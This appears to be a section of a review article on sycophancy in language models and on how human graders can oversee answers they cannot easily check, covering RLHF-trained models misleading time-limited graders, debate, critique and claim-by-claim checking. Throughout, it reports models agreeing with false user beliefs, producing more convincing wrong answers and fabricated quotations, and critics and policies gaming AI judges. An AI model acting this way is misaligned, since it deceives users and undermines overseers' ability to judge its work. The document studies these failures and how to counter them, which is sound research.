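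The base models tested by Yang and colleagues gave in much more often, possibly because the challenges escalated to arguments and citations. Naming an alternative also had a strong effect in Yao and colleagues' study. When the user said "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, the trained models switched 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

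### Newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which have since had successors. The 3,298 prompts were designed to tempt a model into agreeing. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

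Adding a short profile of the user before the prompt, as an assistant with memory might, raised the average rate by 7 points. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The users were invented, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to a user's profile rather than how often the models mislead real people.

A model may also accept a false belief if the user keeps objecting to its answer. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots accepted that the Earth is flat after repeated objections. The university added that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

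### Is the fault inherent in preference data?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. In Cheng's account, a choice between two answers reduces many considerations to one verdict, and agreement with the user is a simple feature that remains when other information is lost. Cheng would instead ask graders what is wrong with an answer, because errors are easier to define and check. The paper reports no experiments. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues as evidence that Claude is less sycophantic because Anthropic trained it with written principles, but in Sharma and colleagues' tests, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on nearly every question.

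The covariance result predicts a rise in sycophancy only when agreeing answers carry more weight, but the public reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Community Alignment suggests that some ways of collecting comparisons produce little bias towards agreement. Asking graders to look for errors would fail when they share the user's misconception.

Replacing the graders with an AI judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasised 20 such values and with others that emphasised their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics for these values and 36.9% with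 the rubrics for their opposites. The effect is small even though the team had picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models directly against sycophancy, and it fell in all of them. They split the GRPO reward into five parts: resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding agreement for its own sake, and being factually correct. On the test set from Sharma and colleagues, the effect of a suggested answer fell by up to 17 points, although training had not included that kind of pressure.

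Such training can go too far, because users are sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a model must still be able to change its mind for good reasons. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model should keep a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and change its answer more readily when it was unsure to begin with. None of the 13 models they tested did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least one. For example, when a user named a different answer, Qwen2.5 Instruct nearly always switched if it had been unsure, but switched only about a quarter of the time on the answers it held most firmly.

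## Answers that graders cannot reliably check

A sycophantic answer relies on what the user already believes. Answers can also mislead people who have no opinion on the question, when the error is too hard to find in the time they have. If those people are grading answers for training, their mistakes become part of the reward.

### Correctness, approval and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an answer's correctness from approval and reward. Approval is whether a person who has checked the answer accepts it as right. Reward is the score from a reward model or program that stands in for that person, and RLHF optimises this score even though developers want correct answers.

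If graders tend to believe answers that quote a statistic, the reward model will score such answers highly whether or not they are right, and the policy will learn to quote statistics. Graders then approve more answers, because the reward model predicted their reaction correctly. With ordinary overoptimisation, a person can often see that the high-scoring answers have become worse, but these answers fool both the graders and a developer who spot-checks a few of them.

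Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Graders approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 60 in total. Training can raise that to 70 in two ways:

| | Right answers | Share of wrong answers approved | Total approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40% | 60 | 67% |
| Model becomes more accurate | 75 | 40% | 70 | 86% |
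| Wrong answers become more convincing | 50 | 60% | 70 | 57% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that graders approve. A developer who sees only the approvals can't tell the last two rows apart. Researchers therefore study the problem with questions whose answers they already know.

### Three minutes to check a long passage

Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. People with no time limit had established the correct answers. For each question, the team kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose one and argue for it.

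After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on about 39,000 general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The other was task-specific and was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.

The team then hired 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge answers to 250 questions. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was correct, using the passage and the model's argument. A passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

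In a parallel experiment, ten students had ten minutes to check each program written by a model. The model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests.

| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Graders' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

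Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%, so the graders in the middle column ended up doing worse than guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after, so they weren't simply taking less care.

The graders probably also became less willing to accept right answers. In the task-specific case, the false positive rate rose by 24 points. If about half the answers were wrong, that alone should have added 12 points to overall approval, but approval rose by only 6.

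Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for wrong answers, which made the errors easier to notice. After RLHF, its arguments consistently supported one answer, its reasoning mistakes were subtler, and its invented or selectively chosen quotations were more persuasive. Within three minutes, a grader can see that a quotation seems to fit the answer, but may not find the paragraph that contradicts it.

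As a control, the team trained models with correctness as the reward, and people judged their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so graders often chose "not sure". The control results suggest that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

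### Whether the finding holds up

The team selected the 250 questions by whether the model answered them correctly before and after RLHF. It was right both times on 100, wrong both times on 100, and right only once on the other 50. The false positive rates are therefore based on about 100 questions. Rises of more than 20 points in these rates are still unlikely to be chance, and 76% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained with the Arena reward. The changes in approval are less certain because they are smaller and depend on how the team reweighted the results to represent the model's usual answers.

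The team didn't vary the time limit or the graders' skill. Three minutes is generous for a volunteer comparing two chatbot answers, but an expert with an hour might have caught most of these errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code cut every passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models didn't see the passage. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the policy could gain reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter for about 98% of questions.

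They then repeated the Arena version with Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passages, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real graders, who can't read a long source for every answer. This argument has some merit, since a reward model scoring medical advice doesn't have access to the relevant studies either. But the original paper didn't mention these conditions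 and presented the set-up as standard practice. Its results are better evidence of what happens when the reward can't detect correctness than of what RLHF usually does.

Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human grading. Their model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people would find those wrong answers more convincing than before. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

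*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some later evidence on a related measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements all became more common. The test measured how often misleading language appeared, not whether graders noticed it, so the finding supports the general concern but doesn't replicate the result on false positives.

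### Critiques and evidence

A grader may judge an answer better with a list of possible faults from a second model. This could work even when that model has the same knowledge as the one that wrote the answer, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws. Labellers found no flaw worth criticising in under 15% of the weakest models' outputs and over 30% of the best models' outputs. Some of those outputs may have been sound, and others may have had faults that neither the critic nor the labeller could see.

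A critique can also mislead. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work help people most. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict for 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers. The team then focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of these, less often than unaided people.

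Showing people only a fact-checker's search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing them its reasoning and verdict as well gave no significant improvement. People who saw the verdict reached 86% accuracy when it was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The search results and quotations alone helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because people still had to reach their own conclusion.

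The quotations no longer helped in a later round, when raters from the same pool had become better at the task. Showing these raters the reasoning, verdict and confidence score significantly lowered their accuracy. Jain and colleagues also cite CriticGPT, an earlier code-checking system. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

### Debate between two models

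With a single critic, the grader has to decide whether the criticism is fair. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge chooses one of the answers. Debate is usually compared with a single adviser, a model told to argue for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), early debates between people, lasting one or two turns, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) was the first to report a benefit on a realistic task, also using QuALITY questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues then used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters could read the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly, and judges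 were told to trust only those.

Two later studies tested debates on facts about the world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. The table compares human judges' accuracy after the discussion with their accuracy before it or without help.

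| Study | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The result from Khan and colleagues is the strongest, but the task suited debate. All the evidence was in one short story, and the judges could rely on the quotations. Without reliable quotations, a debater could have invented a different plot.

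Some of the debate group's gain in the 2026 study may be a return towards chance, because the group started below the 50% that guessing would give. Its final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing either, given that the group had only about 90 people. A second group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debates, but that gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. This group then discussed the debates together, which didn't raise its score further. The best result, 65.3%, came from combining several people's judgements after a debate, with more weight for confident ones.

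Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making models more persuasive. They sampled several arguments and kept the one that another model, which also couldn't see the story, rated most likely to convince the judge. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, but more accurate when they heard a debate. The single-adviser result is evidence, independent of the disputed training runs, that optimising for approval can harm judgement. The debate result suggests that an opponent can reverse the effect, at least when quotations can be checked.

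AI judges benefit less consistently from debates. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has little room to improve, and a persuasive argument for the wrong side can make it change some correct answers to wrong ones.

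*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to work, using code and logic tasks whose answers a program could check. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Debate had no effect for two of the pairs of models tested. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

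### Training against a critic

These studies mostly test whether debate helps someone judge an answer that already exists. If the judge's verdict is also the reward, training can teach the policy to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters made judges more accurate on QuALITY. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether debate also keeps the policy from exploiting a weak judge during long training.

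The Google DeepMind team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One round works as follows:

1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a short critique arguing that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If six votes favour the solution, its author earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

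Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because developers without an answer key don't know when to stop training.

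The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also stops the critic from fully explaining a complicated fault. In concurrent work, also on mathematics, Wells and colleagues found that the critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the solutions became more accurate.

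### Checking one part at a time

A grader who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge a single claim in it. For *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators checked claims from models' long answers against search results, which supported only 55% of the claims. On a shared set of 50 claims, the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.73, higher than experts usually reach when comparing whole answers. The task still often took careful reasoning, because the evidence seldom repeated a claim word for word. Checking claims separately also doesn't show whether an answer left out something important or whether its true statements support its conclusion.

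In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answer them and rate its confidence in each answer. People answered the smaller questions where its confidence was low, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the answers into a final one. The team tried this only on questions where the model had initially been least confident.

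| Type of question | Change in accuracy, compared with unaided people |
|---|---|
| Long passages (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Facts found by searching | +10 points |
| Detecting deception, three datasets | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | −41.7 points |

There were fewer than 200 such questions across eight datasets, so each figure is based on a small number of them. The QuALITY gain is also weak evidence about human judgement, since the model referred only 0.5% of the smaller questions to people. Most of that improvement probably came from the model's own answers.

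The failure on deception is easier to explain. When the task was to decide whether an AI adviser was misleading someone about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the adviser was being deceptive. Splitting a question helps only if the smaller questions cover what the grader needs to find out.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the hardest questions, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the model got right, and the smaller improvement on the others could be due to chance. As in the fact-checking study, people found it much easier to accept a correct suggestion than to reject a wrong one.

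### When graders know less than the model

Some answers don't need a knowledgeable grader. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. A person only has to confirm that the statement proved is the one they meant, so the proof can be far too hard for any grader to follow. An answer key can check short answers, but not the reasoning behind them. When Kenton and colleagues used an answer key instead of the AI judge as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%, higher than with either kind of AI feedback.

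No program can check an explanation of why a currency collapsed, or advice on whether an elderly patient should stop taking a blood thinner before surgery. The evidence is spread over many sources, some of which conflict. Experts may disagree, and the outcome of one case won't show whether the advice was sound. Khan and colleagues say it remains open whether debate would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature, or when a model knows something it can't cite.

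On many questions, paid graders already know less than the models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the majority answer from ordinary raters was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, which is far from today's strongest model. Specialists would probably have done better, especially on the science questions. People can still improve the overall result by handling the questions that they get right and the model gets wrong, but these made up only 8.9% of the total.

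Finding those cases depends on the model's calibration. The fact-checker used by Jain and colleagues was fairly well calibrated, and sending the sentences it was unsure about to groups of people, who could see the quotations, raised accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%. For Xu and colleagues, the best division of questions between people and the model raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the deception tasks, the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. A system that sends people only the cases where the model is unsure would never show them the model's confident errors.
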